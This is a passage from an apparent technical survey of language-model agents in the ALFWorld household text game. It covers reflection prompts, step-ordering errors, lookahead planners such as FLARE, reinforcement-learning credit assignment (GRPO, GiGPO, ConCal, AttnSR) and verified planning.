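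Later studies confirm that ReflAct usually helps in ALFWorld, but the gains are sometimes smaller than first reported. When *SGG-ReflAct* repeated the comparison, the success rate rose from 80.6 to 89.6 percent with GPT-4o and from 45.5 to 62.7 percent with GPT-4o-mini. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose only from 29.9 to 35.8 percent, far below the 60.5 percent originally reported. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and found that the success rate rose from 81.3 to 86.6 percent with Qwen3.5-9B and from 84.3 to 86.6 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2. Both models scored at least 11 points lower without any thoughts than with ReAct.

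The benefit is less consistent outside ALFWorld. In ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, *MetaAct* (2026) found that ReAct and ReflAct each completed three of 60 tasks, although ReflAct earned slightly more partial credit and took 27 percent fewer steps. On the harder tasks in AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, Liu and colleagues found that ReflAct lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 56.1 to 48.7 percent.

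Reflection also doesn't stop errors from accumulating. *SGG-ReflAct* divided ScienceWorld episodes into thirds and found that the share of invalid commands from a ReflAct agent built on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 14.5 percent in the first third to 44.1 percent in the second and 71.4 percent in the last.

### Why do some state records help when others don't?

Kim and colleagues tested whether an agent could get the same benefit just by writing down its state or goal. They used Llama-3.1-8B and varied what the agent wrote before acting.

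| What the agent writes | ALFWorld success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| ReAct thoughts | 29.1 |
| Current state | 28.4 |
| Goal | 20.9 |
| State and goal | 29.9 |
| State, goal and a thought about the next action | 39.6 |
| ReflAct reflection | 60.5 |

Stating only the goal made the agent perform worse, and stating the current state made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that the agent benefits from reasoning about how its state relates to its goal. These results seem to conflict with *StateAct*, in which writing down the goal and state at every step raised success rates with most models.

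Much of the conflict comes from a difference in design. StateAct adds the goal and state to the agent's thoughts, whereas the variants that write only the goal or the state replace those thoughts. An agent that writes only "put a clean knife on the countertop" still has to work out that it should go to the sink. The variant closest to StateAct, which includes the goal, the state and a thought about the next action, beat ReAct by about ten points. StateAct's own gains with GPT-3.5 and Mixtral were similar.

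Some of the remaining gap between that variant and ReflAct may come from the ReflAct agent learning to think more often, rather than from the content of its reflections. The solved example in the ReflAct prompt has a reflection before each of its six commands, while the ReAct example has only three thoughts. The size of the gap is also uncertain, because ReflAct scored 35.8 percent in the later study, less than the 39.6 percent the variant scored in the original study.

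A record must also be accurate. When Kim and colleagues replaced ReAct's thoughts with state descriptions from a separately trained model, performance fell, which they attribute to incorrect guidance from that model. Kumar and colleagues used hand-written rules to keep their record correct and let agents query it, for example about where a mug might be. Access to this record improved both ReAct and ReflAct agents.

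The most useful records cover what the agent hasn't seen as well as what it has. *Agent-BRACE* (2026) criticizes StateAct and similar methods for reducing the belief state to a single best guess. Kumar and colleagues tested records with and without the possible locations of unseen objects, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. A record of past observations alone helped in some cases, but adding the possible locations helped consistently. The fuller record had an advantage in this test, because its list of locations came from ALFWorld's own rules for placing objects and gave the agents information they couldn't have obtained even by remembering their observations perfectly.

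The agent also has to use the record. *SGG-ReflAct* gave a ReflAct agent a list of subgoals at the start of each ScienceWorld task, which raised its success rate by only 1.9 points. Telling the agent to compare its state with the current subgoal at every step added another 6.1 points.

Stronger models have less need for an external record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed most of the ALFWorld games without one, and the record mainly saved it a few steps. One game it failed without the record required it to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can. It searched the fridge, countertops, shelves, cabinets and drawers until it ran out of steps. The egg was in the garbage can from the start, an unlikely place to look for something to heat. With the record's list of possible locations, the agent eventually checked there and completed the task.

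## Why do agents take steps in the wrong order?

An agent can keep track of where it is and what it is holding and still take steps in the wrong order. Suppose the goal is to put a heated mug on the side table, and the agent is at the table holding a cold mug. It needs to go to the microwave, heat the mug, come back and put it down, which takes four commands, but many models put the cold mug down immediately, which takes one.

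False beliefs about the room explain only some of these mistakes. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) asked 18 models to choose the next action at single moments from ALFWorld and several other environments. They separately asked the models factual questions about the same moments, such as what the agent was carrying or whether its last command had worked. For the six most accurate models, 73 to 85 percent of the wrong actions came at moments where the model had answered every factual question correctly. One of the models, Jev, picks from a list without writing out any reasoning. In ALFWorld, telling Jev the next subgoal raised its accuracy by 16 points, while no set of facts about the room raised it by more than 5.

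### How often do models skip the extra step?

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* compares chores that have a fixed order with chores that don't. An agent must heat a mug before delivering it, but it can put two pencils in a drawer in either order. The study tested six agents, which all chose from the admissible actions without writing out their reasoning. Three use decision models (Jev, Perplexity's Decider v1.2 and OpenAI's GPT Decisions), which return a probability for each option on a list. The other three use general language models with reasoning turned off. One of these uses GPT-6 Luna. The other two use Qwen3.8-27B, but one takes the model's choice from a written answer and the other from the probabilities of its first token.

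The table gives success rates in percent. The "treat first" columns combine the cleaning, heating and cooling chores.

| Agent | Two objects, seen rooms | Treat first, seen rooms | Two objects, unseen rooms | Treat first, unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 70.8 | 14.7 | 76.5 | 12.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 83.3 | 41.2 | 76.5 | 52.0 |
| GPT Decisions | 62.5 | 26.5 | 58.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written answer | 79.2 | 23.5 | 52.9 | 16.0 |
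| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 75.0 | 17.6 | 82.4 | 38.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.5 | 8.8 | 76.5 | 30.7 |

Every agent did worse when it had to treat the object first. The length of the chores can't be the reason, because the two-object chores need more commands. The exact scores are less reliable than this pattern, since each agent played each game only once. GPT-6 Luna's score on two-object chores was twice as high on one test set as on the other, but the sets have only 24 and 17 such games.

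Agents may also skip steps because they favor commands that mention something in the goal. The goal "put a heated mug on the side table", for example, names the mug and the table but not the microwave. Yang and colleagues found this preference in Jev when they looked at moments in the seen games when the agent had all the information it needed and had to go somewhere or open something. Jev chose correctly 99 percent of the time when a command that named something in the goal was correct, but only 36 percent of the time when all such commands were wrong. In the second case, it picked one of those wrong commands 56 percent of the time. When it was holding a butter knife that it had to wash before putting in a drawer, it gave "go to drawer 1" a probability of 60 percent. In ALFWorld, the step that agents skip usually takes place somewhere the goal doesn't mention, so it is hard to tell whether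 they misunderstand the order or are matching words.

### Does the model know what has to come first?

*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* includes a more controlled test, based on 116 moments when the agent stood at the destination holding an object it hadn't yet cleaned, heated or cooled. Each model was given the same choice twice, once with the full goal and once without the instruction about where to put the object, so that "put a heated mug on the side table" became "heat a mug". The history, the room and the list of commands stayed the same.

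When the goal included both treating and placing the object, Jev gave 63.8 percent of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6 percent to actions that led toward treating it. When the goal left out the placement, the figures were 2.5 and 77.6 percent. All six agents shifted in the same direction. The researchers conclude that the models can identify the required step, but the easier subgoal makes them less likely to choose it.

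The shorter goal also turns an adjective, "heated", into an instruction, "heat", and this change may account for much of the effect. ALFWorld's own goals use both kinds of wording. "Clean some butterknife and put it in drawer" lists the steps in order, while "put a clean butterknife in drawer" describes only the result. Yang and colleagues asked Jev for the next subgoal at 64 moments when the object still needed treatment. Jev was always right with the first wording but right only 33 percent of the time with the second, and all its wrong answers skipped straight to putting the object away. So Jev often doesn't treat the adjective "clean" as a step it has to carry out.

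Even when Jev can name the next subgoal, it doesn't always act on it. With the first wording, it chose an acceptable command 68 percent of the time. When a program asked it for the subgoal and then added its answer to the prompt, the figure rose to 86 percent. Jev also tends to follow the order in which the goal mentions the steps. It did well 69 percent of the time when the goal mentioned cleaning first, but only 24 percent when the goal was to put the knife in the drawer "after cleaning it".

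General advice barely helps. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* added the sentence "Consider possible dependencies among task requirements" to the prompt at the same 116 moments and let each agent play on. Success rates changed by −2.8 to +5.2 points. The paper then added an example explaining that a mug must be heated before it goes on a table, which is almost the answer to some of the games. With the example, the two Qwen agents and GPT Decisions gained 11 to 17 points over the original prompt, Jev gained five, GPT-6 Luna changed little, and Decider lost four.

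A rule that names the missing command seems to work better. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, built on GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning turned off, that had to put a cool tomato in the microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then entered "look" twenty times in a row until its 40 steps ran out. The researchers had a coding agent study episodes from 50 training games and write a short list of rules for the model's prompt. The first rule explains that adjectives such as "cool" are actions and gives the command for each. With the list, the agent skipped the required action in 11.5 percent of cleaning, heating and cooling chores, down from 35.9 percent. Its overall success rate on 50 other games rose from 56.7 to 78.7 percent, though some of that gain came from a rule against getting stuck in loops.

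### Can a model recognize the right order afterwards?

A model that chooses actions badly may still judge them well once it has seen what happened next. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* tests this by asking models whether each action in a recorded episode made a useful contribution to the goal. In one episode, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug in cold, took it out, heated it and put it back. The table gives Jev's scores, from 0 to 1, with the record cut off at the action being judged and with the whole episode visible.

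| Action | Record up to the action | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Take it out again | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Put the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Jev did better when it saw the rest of the episode, but it still rated the premature placement above going to the microwave. It also rated opening the microwave above heating the mug, even though the game doesn't require the agent to open the microwave first.

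Jev's scores also depend on how the question is worded. The researchers compared two questions on 462 episodes, with the whole episode visible each time. When the question was whether the action had helped, Jev scored actions that achieved a subgoal 0.36 higher, on average, than actions that did nothing. When the question was whether the task would succeed after the action, the gap was only 0.05, because the answer is the same for every action in an episode.

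These scores are good enough to train another model. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B by reinforcement learning, which normally gives every action in an episode credit or blame according to the outcome. They added Jev's opinion of each action:

$$A_t = A_t^{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,(s_t - \bar{s}).$$

Here $A_t$ is the training signal for action $t$, $s_t$ is Jev's score for that action, and $\bar{s}$ is the average of Jev's scores over eight attempts at the same game. Training makes an action more likely if its score is above this average. Jev is not used after training.

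The trained model completed 82.9 percent of the seen games, compared with 72.8 percent for the same model trained on outcomes alone. Jev completed 42.9 percent when it chose the actions. On the chores that require treatment first, the trained model completed 86.8 percent and Jev 14.7 percent. The question put to Jev mattered here too. When Jev had to say whether the task would succeed, the trained model completed only 69.3 percent. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, Jev's scores raised the success rate from 56.8 to 71.4 percent. The size of the gain is uncertain because the outcome-only results come from an earlier publication, and the researchers repeated each trained model's evaluation but not its training.

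The outcome-only model completed about 74 percent of the chores that require treating an object first and 54 percent of the two-object chores, the reverse of the pattern in the untrained agents. Training with only a final reward was apparently enough to teach a small model that "hot" means using the microwave.

### Is step-by-step reasoning greedy?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, offer a general explanation for such failures. They argue that a language model reasoning one step at a time behaves like a greedy policy, which always takes the action that looks best at the moment:

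$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{u}(s, a).$$

The score $\hat{u}(s,a)$ measures how good action $a$ looks in state $s$. It might reflect how plausible the action seems as a next step, without accounting for what follows.

This can fail, as in the cold mug example. Suppose the agent has five commands left and earns a reward of 1 for finishing the chore. The local scores below are Jev's average probabilities from the 116 moments.

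```
At the side table with a cold mug, five commands left
│
├── put mug on table (local score 0.64)
│     └── take mug → go to microwave → heat mug → go to table
│           └── no commands left: reward 0
│
└── go to microwave (local score 0.15)
      └── heat mug → go to table → put mug on table
            └── chore finished: reward 1
```

A greedy agent compares 0.64 with 0.15 and puts the mug down, while an agent that follows each branch to its end compares 0 with 1 and goes to the microwave. With six commands left, both branches could succeed, and the wrong choice would waste only two commands if the agent noticed its mistake.

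Wang and colleagues prove three propositions about greedy choice.

1. Take any local score that prefers one action to another. There is an environment in which the greedy agent earns nothing while a better agent earns a reward as large as you like. The proof uses a tree like the one above, with the reward on the branch that has the lower score.
2. Beam search doesn't solve the problem. This method keeps several partial sequences of actions instead of one, but it still ranks them by their local scores. If it keeps $B$ sequences, an environment can offer $B + 1$ bad first actions with higher scores than the good one. The search then drops the good action at the first step.
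3. A single step of lookahead can be enough. In some environments, an agent that follows the local score earns nothing, while an agent that looks one step ahead earns the maximum. "One step" here means one step beyond the action under consideration, because the proof adds the reward for that action to the reward for the next.

Lookahead has limits too. Wang and colleagues show that an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead in an episode of $H$ steps can fall short of the best result by at least

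$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. With 50 steps and a lookahead of three, that is twelve full rewards. The mug chore has the same problem on a small scale. The only reward comes with the fourth command, so an agent that looked three commands ahead and counted only finished chores would see no difference between its options. It needs some way to tell that a hot mug at the microwave is better than a cold one on the table.

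### How does FLARE look ahead?

Wang and colleagues built a planner, FLARE, that adds lookahead to an existing agent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. The search tries out many possible futures and spends most of its effort on the promising ones. Before each real action, FLARE does the following:

1. A language model proposes up to eight actions worth considering.
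2. FLARE simulates 16 possible futures, each up to three actions long.
3. A language model compares the simulated futures and gives each one a score. If a future closely resembles an earlier one, FLARE reuses the old score.
4. FLARE passes each score back to every action that led to it. The value $Q(s,a)$ of an action is the average score of the futures that include it. This is backward value propagation, and it lets a good result at the end of a branch raise the value of the first step.
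5. FLARE carries out the first action with the highest value, then discards the rest of the plan and starts again from the new state. An error in the scores therefore commits the agent to only one action.

To decide which action to simulate next, FLARE picks the one with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + 1.4\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,a) + 1}},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of simulations through the current state and $N(s,a)$ is the number that tried action $a$. Suppose that three simulations put the mug down, with an average score of 0.6, and one went to the microwave and scored 0.3. The formula gives 1.42 for putting the mug down and 1.47 for the microwave, so FLARE explores the microwave again despite its lower score. A greedy agent would never return to it.

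Most of the experiments use questions about a graph of facts. The agent starts at one item, such as a person, and follows links to the answer. It searches a part of the graph that is certain to contain a correct path, so missing information can't cause a failure. The table averages results over four language models and two agent designs for three sets of questions. The last two columns show the share of first steps that fell into a trap and the share of runs that succeeded after a first mistake. All figures are percentages.

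| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Fell into a trap | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best local score | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 55.6 | 5.4 |
| Beam search | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 71.9 | 11.4 |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 17.8 | 29.7 |

FLARE did best on every measure. Llama-3.1-8B with FLARE beat the much larger GPT-4o without FLARE in five of six comparisons and trailed it by 0.1 points in the other. FLARE used about 21,000 tokens per question with a cap on proposed actions, and about 61,000 without the cap to reach similar accuracy. Most of the remaining failures were loops and runs that stopped too early.

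The trap figures are less surprising than they look, because a trap is defined as a first step that has one of the highest local scores but leads somewhere much worse than another available step. Any method that follows local scores will tend to take it. More importantly, the researchers programmed the greedy agent in these experiments to pick the highest score. Its failures are good evidence that greedy choice works badly on these graphs, but they don't establish that a language model reasoning freely makes greedy choices.

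Wang and colleagues also tested FLARE on 200 ALFWorld tasks with GPT-4o-mini. ReAct completed 61.3 percent, ReAct with beam search 66.7 percent, and Reflexion, in which the agent writes notes on its failures, 64.2 percent. An ordinary tree search that didn't replan after each action reached 73.5 percent, and FLARE reached 77.8 percent. An agent that thinks before it acts and was trained by reinforcement learning reached 77.4 percent, less than one task in 200 behind FLARE. Wang and colleagues count that agent as only partly using lookahead, so its score suggests that explicit lookahead isn't essential for these chores.

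This account of the failures also fits the graphs better than the household tasks. It describes early mistakes as irreversible, but an ALFWorld agent can usually pick the cold mug up again. Such a mistake becomes final only if the agent runs out of steps or never identifies what went wrong.

### Does an agent need lookahead to get the order right?

The three propositions are worst-case results, so they prove that greedy choice fails in some environments, but not that ALFWorld is one of them. They also depend on the local score being short-sighted. If $\hat{u}(s,a)$ equals the best total reward that can follow action $a$, picking the highest-scoring action at every step is optimal. Wang and colleagues don't assume that a language model's score has this property. Jev's score clearly lacks it at the table with the cold mug, but training or a rule in the prompt could improve a model's scoring.

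In ALFWorld, a good rule is enough to get the steps in the right order. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent can solve the games with a fixed search order and one observed fact per receptacle, which doesn't require comparing possible futures. Singh and colleagues also tested their method on Qwen3.6-27B. With a rule list written for that model and its reasoning turned off, it completed 98.0 percent of their 50 test games, up from 82.7 percent. That agent almost always gets the order right without explicit lookahead.

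Lookahead can still help a model that has no such rule, if something can predict the results of its actions. Yang and colleagues tested this with Jev in ALFWorld. Before each decision, a program ran every admissible command in a copy of the game. In one version of the test, the program showed Jev the game's reply to each command. In another, it also showed which new commands would become possible, such as cleaning the knife after going to the sink. The table gives the percentage of the 134 unseen games that Jev completed.

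| What Jev saw | Two objects | Clean | Heat | Cool | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The commands alone | 53 | 19 | 9 | 5 | 31 |
| Commands and replies | 100 | 42 | 39 | 19 | 59 |
| Commands, replies and new commands | 100 | 77 | 78 | 81 | 87 |

The replies mostly helped Jev find things, because the copy of the game showed what was in a cabinet before the agent went there. With the replies, the success rate on two-object chores, which require a lot of searching but no fixed order, rose to 100 percent. Adding the list of new commands then roughly doubled the scores for cleaning and heating and quadrupled the score for cooling. This is good evidence that Jev can put steps in the right order when it can see what each one makes possible. A simple rule that matched words in the goal with words in the predicted results completed only 18 of the 134 games, so much of Jev's success depended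 on its own judgement.

Yang and colleagues' program needs a perfect copy of the house, which they acknowledge a real household agent doesn't have. FLARE has the same requirement, because its search needs to know what state each action leads to. Yang and colleagues' program also looks only one command ahead, and the computation needed would grow quickly with each further step.

A language model could make the predictions itself, but its errors would then affect the plan. Huang and colleagues measured this effect on written planning problems, using open-ended questions about what is reachable, which the model had to answer itself rather than judge a given answer. Qwen3.5-27B answered 56.9 percent correctly by reasoning step by step, and 70.0 percent when the researchers gave it a complete, correct list of reachable states. When it had to write a program to produce the list, its accuracy fell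 to 35.4 percent, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly. The model also did worse with a false list that supported the wrong answer than with no list. These questions are harder than deciding where to take a cold mug, but the results show why lookahead depends on accurate predictions.

This argument applies less clearly to models that reason at length before acting. Such a model can write that the mug will still be cold if put down now, and then go to the microwave. That is a form of lookahead, even without a search tree or a separate simulator. Results so far are mixed on whether models use their reasoning this way.

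The largest gain from reasoning was in a model that did poorly without it. In *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026), the open model OLMo3 completed 4.5 percent of the unseen ALFWorld games without reasoning and 33.6 percent with it, using about 227,000 tokens per episode. Singh and colleagues found that reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's success rate from 56.7 to 71.3 percent but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's from 82.7 to 77.3 percent. The drop for Qwen3.6-27B is fewer than three of the 50 games, so it could easily be chance. Both models did better with the list of rules and no reasoning than with reasoning and no list. Singh and colleagues suggest that without the list, a reasoning model has to work out the rules again in every episode and sometimes gets them wrong.

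None of these comparisons counts order mistakes separately, so some of the gains may come from better searching or fewer loops. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) found that, in tasks with camera images, thinking improved planning by Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 but made them worse at precise movements. The text version of ALFWorld does not include such movements.

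Li and colleagues made the most recent comparison, although they pooled results from all their environments. GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasoned before each answer, chose an acceptable action 88.4 percent of the time, compared with 81.1 percent for the best model that didn't reason. It also made fewer factual mistakes. But in 85 percent of the cases where it chose a wrong action, it had answered all the factual questions correctly, the highest share of any model in the study.

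## How do some agents solve almost every ALFWorld task?

Most agents that solve more than 95 percent of ALFWorld's games either use a language model trained on thousands of practice attempts or check their plans against stored knowledge of the house. Agents that check their plans leave the language model unchanged and add rules, verified facts or a world model, which predicts how the house will respond to a command. Both methods give the agent knowledge of these particular chores, so a high score could reflect general planning ability or just mastery of ALFWorld's six kinds of task.

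### Why did BUTLER stop at 37 percent?

BUTLER almost never produced a valid command during reinforcement learning, so Shridhar and colleagues instead trained it to imitate ALFWorld's rule-based expert, using a method called DAgger. The agent plays the game, and the expert supplies the command it would choose in each situation the agent reaches. This teaches the agent to recover from its own mistakes, which rarely appear in recordings of the expert playing.

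The table gives success rates in percent for agents trained on all six types of chore.

| Version of the agent | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Copies recorded expert episodes | 10 | 9 |
| Learns from the expert during its own play | 19 | 22 |
| Also tries other wordings when a command fails | 40 | 37 |

BUTLER gained the most from trying a different command after one failed. Without that feature, it got stuck repeating failed commands, much as later language-model agents do.

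BUTLER started with pretrained word representations, but it had to learn from the games how to write commands and carry out chores. In 2021, Micheli and Fleuret trained an agent from GPT-2, which could already write English. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) lists the GPT-2 agent's success rate as 69 percent.

Reinforcement learning became practical once the untrained model could complete some games. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B completed 17.7 percent of games with ReAct prompting before any training. At that rate, if all games were equally hard, eight attempts at one game would include at least one success 79 percent of the time.

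The untrained baseline varies with the prompt and the test games. *AttnSR* reports 26.6 percent for the same model.

### How does a model learn from its own attempts?

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train these agents. The model attempts the same game several times, and the training program compares each attempt with the others. If attempt $i$ earns a total reward $R_i$, its advantage is

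$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. In practice, programs add a tiny constant to $\sigma_R$ to avoid dividing by zero.

Suppose the model attempts the heated-mug task four times, and only the first attempt succeeds. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

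| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Training then makes the text the model wrote in attempt 1 more likely and the text in the other three less likely. A limit on how far any probability can move keeps one lucky episode from changing the model too much.

If three of the four attempts had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of only 0.58 and the failure would have −1.73. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the outcomes. So a game is useful for training only while the model completes it on some attempts and fails on others.

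### Which commands deserve the credit?

GRPO gives every command in an episode the same advantage. If the *AutoManual* agent's heated-mug episode were the only success in its group, the command that heated the mug at the microwave would get an advantage of 1.73, and so would the failed attempt to heat it from the shelf. If the agent instead found and heated the mug but ran out of steps before reaching the cabinet, training would discourage every command in the episode, including the one that heated the mug.

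These errors partly average out. If one attempt in four succeeds, and the agent heats the mug in every success and half of the failures, the heating command gets an average advantage of about 0.35. The model still learns to heat the mug, but it needs more attempts. Working out which commands helped is called credit assignment.

GiGPO, a method that builds on GRPO, compares commands that the agent chose in the same situation. It looks for moments when several attempts at one game reached the same observed state, then compares what happened afterwards. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Value Calibration via Continuation Sharing for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, write the combined advantage as

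$$A_t^{(i)} = A_i + \beta\,\frac{G_t^{(i)} - \bar{G}}{d}.$$

Here $G_t^{(i)}$ is the reward that followed step $t$ of attempt $i$, reduced by 5 percent for each step of delay. $\bar{G}$ is its average over all visits to that state, $d$ sets the scale, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the comparison.

Suppose the goal is to put a hot mug on the side table, but in three attempts the agent arrives there with a cold one. The table shows the step-level part of the advantage, with $d = 1$.

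| Next command | What followed | $G$ | $G - \bar{G}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| go to microwave | success with the fourth command | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| put mug on table | success with the sixth command, after picking the mug up again | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| put mug on table | failure | 0 | −0.54 |

Going to the microwave gets the most credit, as it should. But putting the cold mug down gets positive credit in one attempt and negative in another, because each estimate depends on what the agent happened to do later.

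Chen and colleagues' method, ConCal, reduces this dependence by pooling attempts that reached the same state by the same command. Suppose three attempts go from the shelf to the microwave with the mug. Judged by what happened next, arriving there was worth 0.9 in two attempts and 0 in the third, which later failed, so the average is 0.6. With three attempts in the pool, ConCal gives this average a weight of three-quarters and each attempt's own result a weight of one-quarter. This raises the value of arriving there in the failed attempt from 0 to 0.45. The program then passes the revised values back to earlier commands.

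Chen and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on ALFWorld's training games. They ran 150 updates, each using eight attempts at each of 16 games, or 19,200 attempts in total. The model saw the admissible actions and its last two steps. The table gives success rates in percent on 128 episodes from the seen split. The results for the first three methods come from earlier publications.

| Method | Basis for crediting a command | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
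|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | outcome of the whole episode | 77.9 | 83.3 |
| GiGPO | also what followed it in that attempt | 90.9 | 94.3 |
| GraphGPO | also its distance from success on a map of all attempts | 92.7 | 95.3 |
| ConCal | also what followed it in several attempts | 95.3 | 97.1 |

The smaller model trained with GiGPO did better than the larger one trained with GRPO, so credit assignment mattered more here than model size. For each training run, Chen and colleagues reported whichever of the last three saved versions scored best on these test episodes, which may slightly inflate ConCal's scores.

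Even the improved credit estimates are rough. Chen and colleagues compared pairs of commands from the same situation and used separate attempts to estimate which was better. GiGPO's estimates agreed with this ordering for 58.8 percent of the ALFWorld pairs, and ConCal's for 61.2 percent. The ordering was itself noisy because it came from only four attempts per game. Evidently, a model can learn these tasks from weak signals if it gets enough of them.

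### How much do step-level rewards add?

*AttnSR* compares several methods on all 274 test games. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 3,553 training games in four passes, with one attempt per game. Their baseline is PPO, which received a reward only for the final outcome. PPO is an older form of reinforcement learning in which a second network, the critic, estimates during an episode how well it will end.

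| Method | Source of the step-level signal | Seen (of 140) | Unseen (of 134) | All (of 274) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | 130 | 120 | 250 |
| AgentPRM | a model trained to estimate progress | 130 | 122 | 252 |
| FlowTracer | flow of information through the model's attention | 135 | 127 | 262 |
| TARL | a language model acting as judge | 135 | 130 | 265 |
| AttnSR | attention from later steps to earlier ones | 135 | 131 | 266 |

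AttnSR uses the trained model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each piece of text draws on earlier text. It works backwards from the last step to find the steps that later decisions drew on most. Those steps share a bonus of at most a quarter of the reward for success if the attempt did better than the recent average, or a penalty if it did worse. *AttnSR* acknowledges that attention shows what the model drew on, which may differ from what caused the success.

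Most of the improvement comes from rewarding only the outcome, which raised the number of completed games from 73 to 250. The best step-level method added 16 more. The number of updates also matters. An agent trained with GRPO completed only 191 games after about the same number of practice attempts but far fewer updates.

AttnSR's extra successes came from the four harder types of task, which require the agent to clean, heat or cool an object, or to move two objects. It completed three to five more games than PPO in each. PPO already completed all 59 pick-and-place games and 30 of the 31 examine-in-light games, and AttnSR did no better on these. On the 246 games that both agents completed, AttnSR took slightly more steps on average, 12.0 compared with 11.2 for PPO.

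These agents had no fixed step limit, and their failed episodes averaged 58 to 109 steps. But about nine in ten of AttnSR's episodes ended within 31 steps, so with a 50-step limit it would probably have lost only a few successes. Each method had only one training run, and the one-game difference between AttnSR and TARL is too small to rank them.

Training can also teach a model how the game responds to actions before it practises the tasks. Xu and colleagues first rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for predicting the game's next reply, scoring each prediction by how close its meaning was to that of the real reply. This raised the model's success rate on games outside the training distribution from 15.6 to 31.8 percent, even though it had received no reward for completing tasks. After further training on the tasks themselves, it completed 81.8 percent of these games, compared with 71.9 percent for a model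 trained without the prediction stage.

How the model learned to predict made a large difference. When Xu and colleagues trained it to reproduce the replies word for word, its success rate fell to 2.1 percent, and later training on the chores raised it to only 55.2 percent. Practice at prediction therefore helps only if the model keeps its ability to act.

### How can an agent check a plan before acting?

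Qu's agent, Active Epistemic Control, completed an average of 98.7 percent of the ALFWorld test games by keeping facts it had observed separate from facts it had only predicted. It works as follows:

1. A language model proposes several plans and lists the preconditions of each, such as the mug being in cabinet 6.
2. For each unknown precondition, a world model estimates the probability that it is true and how uncertain that estimate is.
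3. If the probability is close to 50 percent or the uncertainty is high, the agent goes and checks. Otherwise, it uses the prediction to discard plans that conflict with it.
4. A verifier examines the best remaining plan. It accepts the plan only if every precondition is an observed fact or follows from observed facts, and if the listed effects of the actions lead to the goal.
5. If a command fails or an observation contradicts the plan, the agent plans again.

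A false prediction can make the agent discard a good plan, but it can't make the verifier accept a bad one. Qu proves that a plan the agent commits to is feasible with probability at least

$$1 - \sum_{p \in Q} \varepsilon(p),$$

where $Q$ is the set of facts the agent has checked and $\varepsilon(p)$ is the chance that it misread fact $p$. If the agent checks 20 facts and misreads each with a probability of 0.1 percent, the plan is feasible at least 98 percent of the time.

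The proof assumes that the verifier's rules are correct. The precondition that Logeswaran and colleagues wrote for heating would break this assumption, because it would let the agent heat a mug from across the room. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the agent will find a feasible plan before it runs out of steps.

Qu's agent has much more than a language model to work with. It has a list of the kinds of fact that matter in ALFWorld, including where objects are, which doors are open, and whether an object is clean, hot or cool. It also has inference rules, short routines for checking facts, the verifier, and a world model from an earlier system called WALL-E.

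WALL-E learns rules from its failures. For example, if its language model predicts that the agent can heat an object while standing at the shelf, and the game prints "Nothing happens", the system can learn a rule that overrides such predictions. It also revises its plans when they go wrong. Qu's comparison lists a later version, WALL-E 2.0, at 98.3 percent. Both reported figures are averages of the success rates for the six types of chore, and each agent failed about two of the 134 games.

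Removing the verifier lowered the success rate of Qu's agent from 98 to 91 percent. Learning from failures raised the success rate from 88 percent to about 98 percent after three or four rounds. Qu doesn't specify which games supplied the failures. If they included the test games, the final score would partly reflect practice on those games.

The added components also made the choice of language model matter less. The agent completed 98 percent of the games with GPT-4 and 91 percent with Llama-3-8B. In the *ReflAct* study, a ReAct agent using the similar Llama-3.1-8B completed 29 percent.

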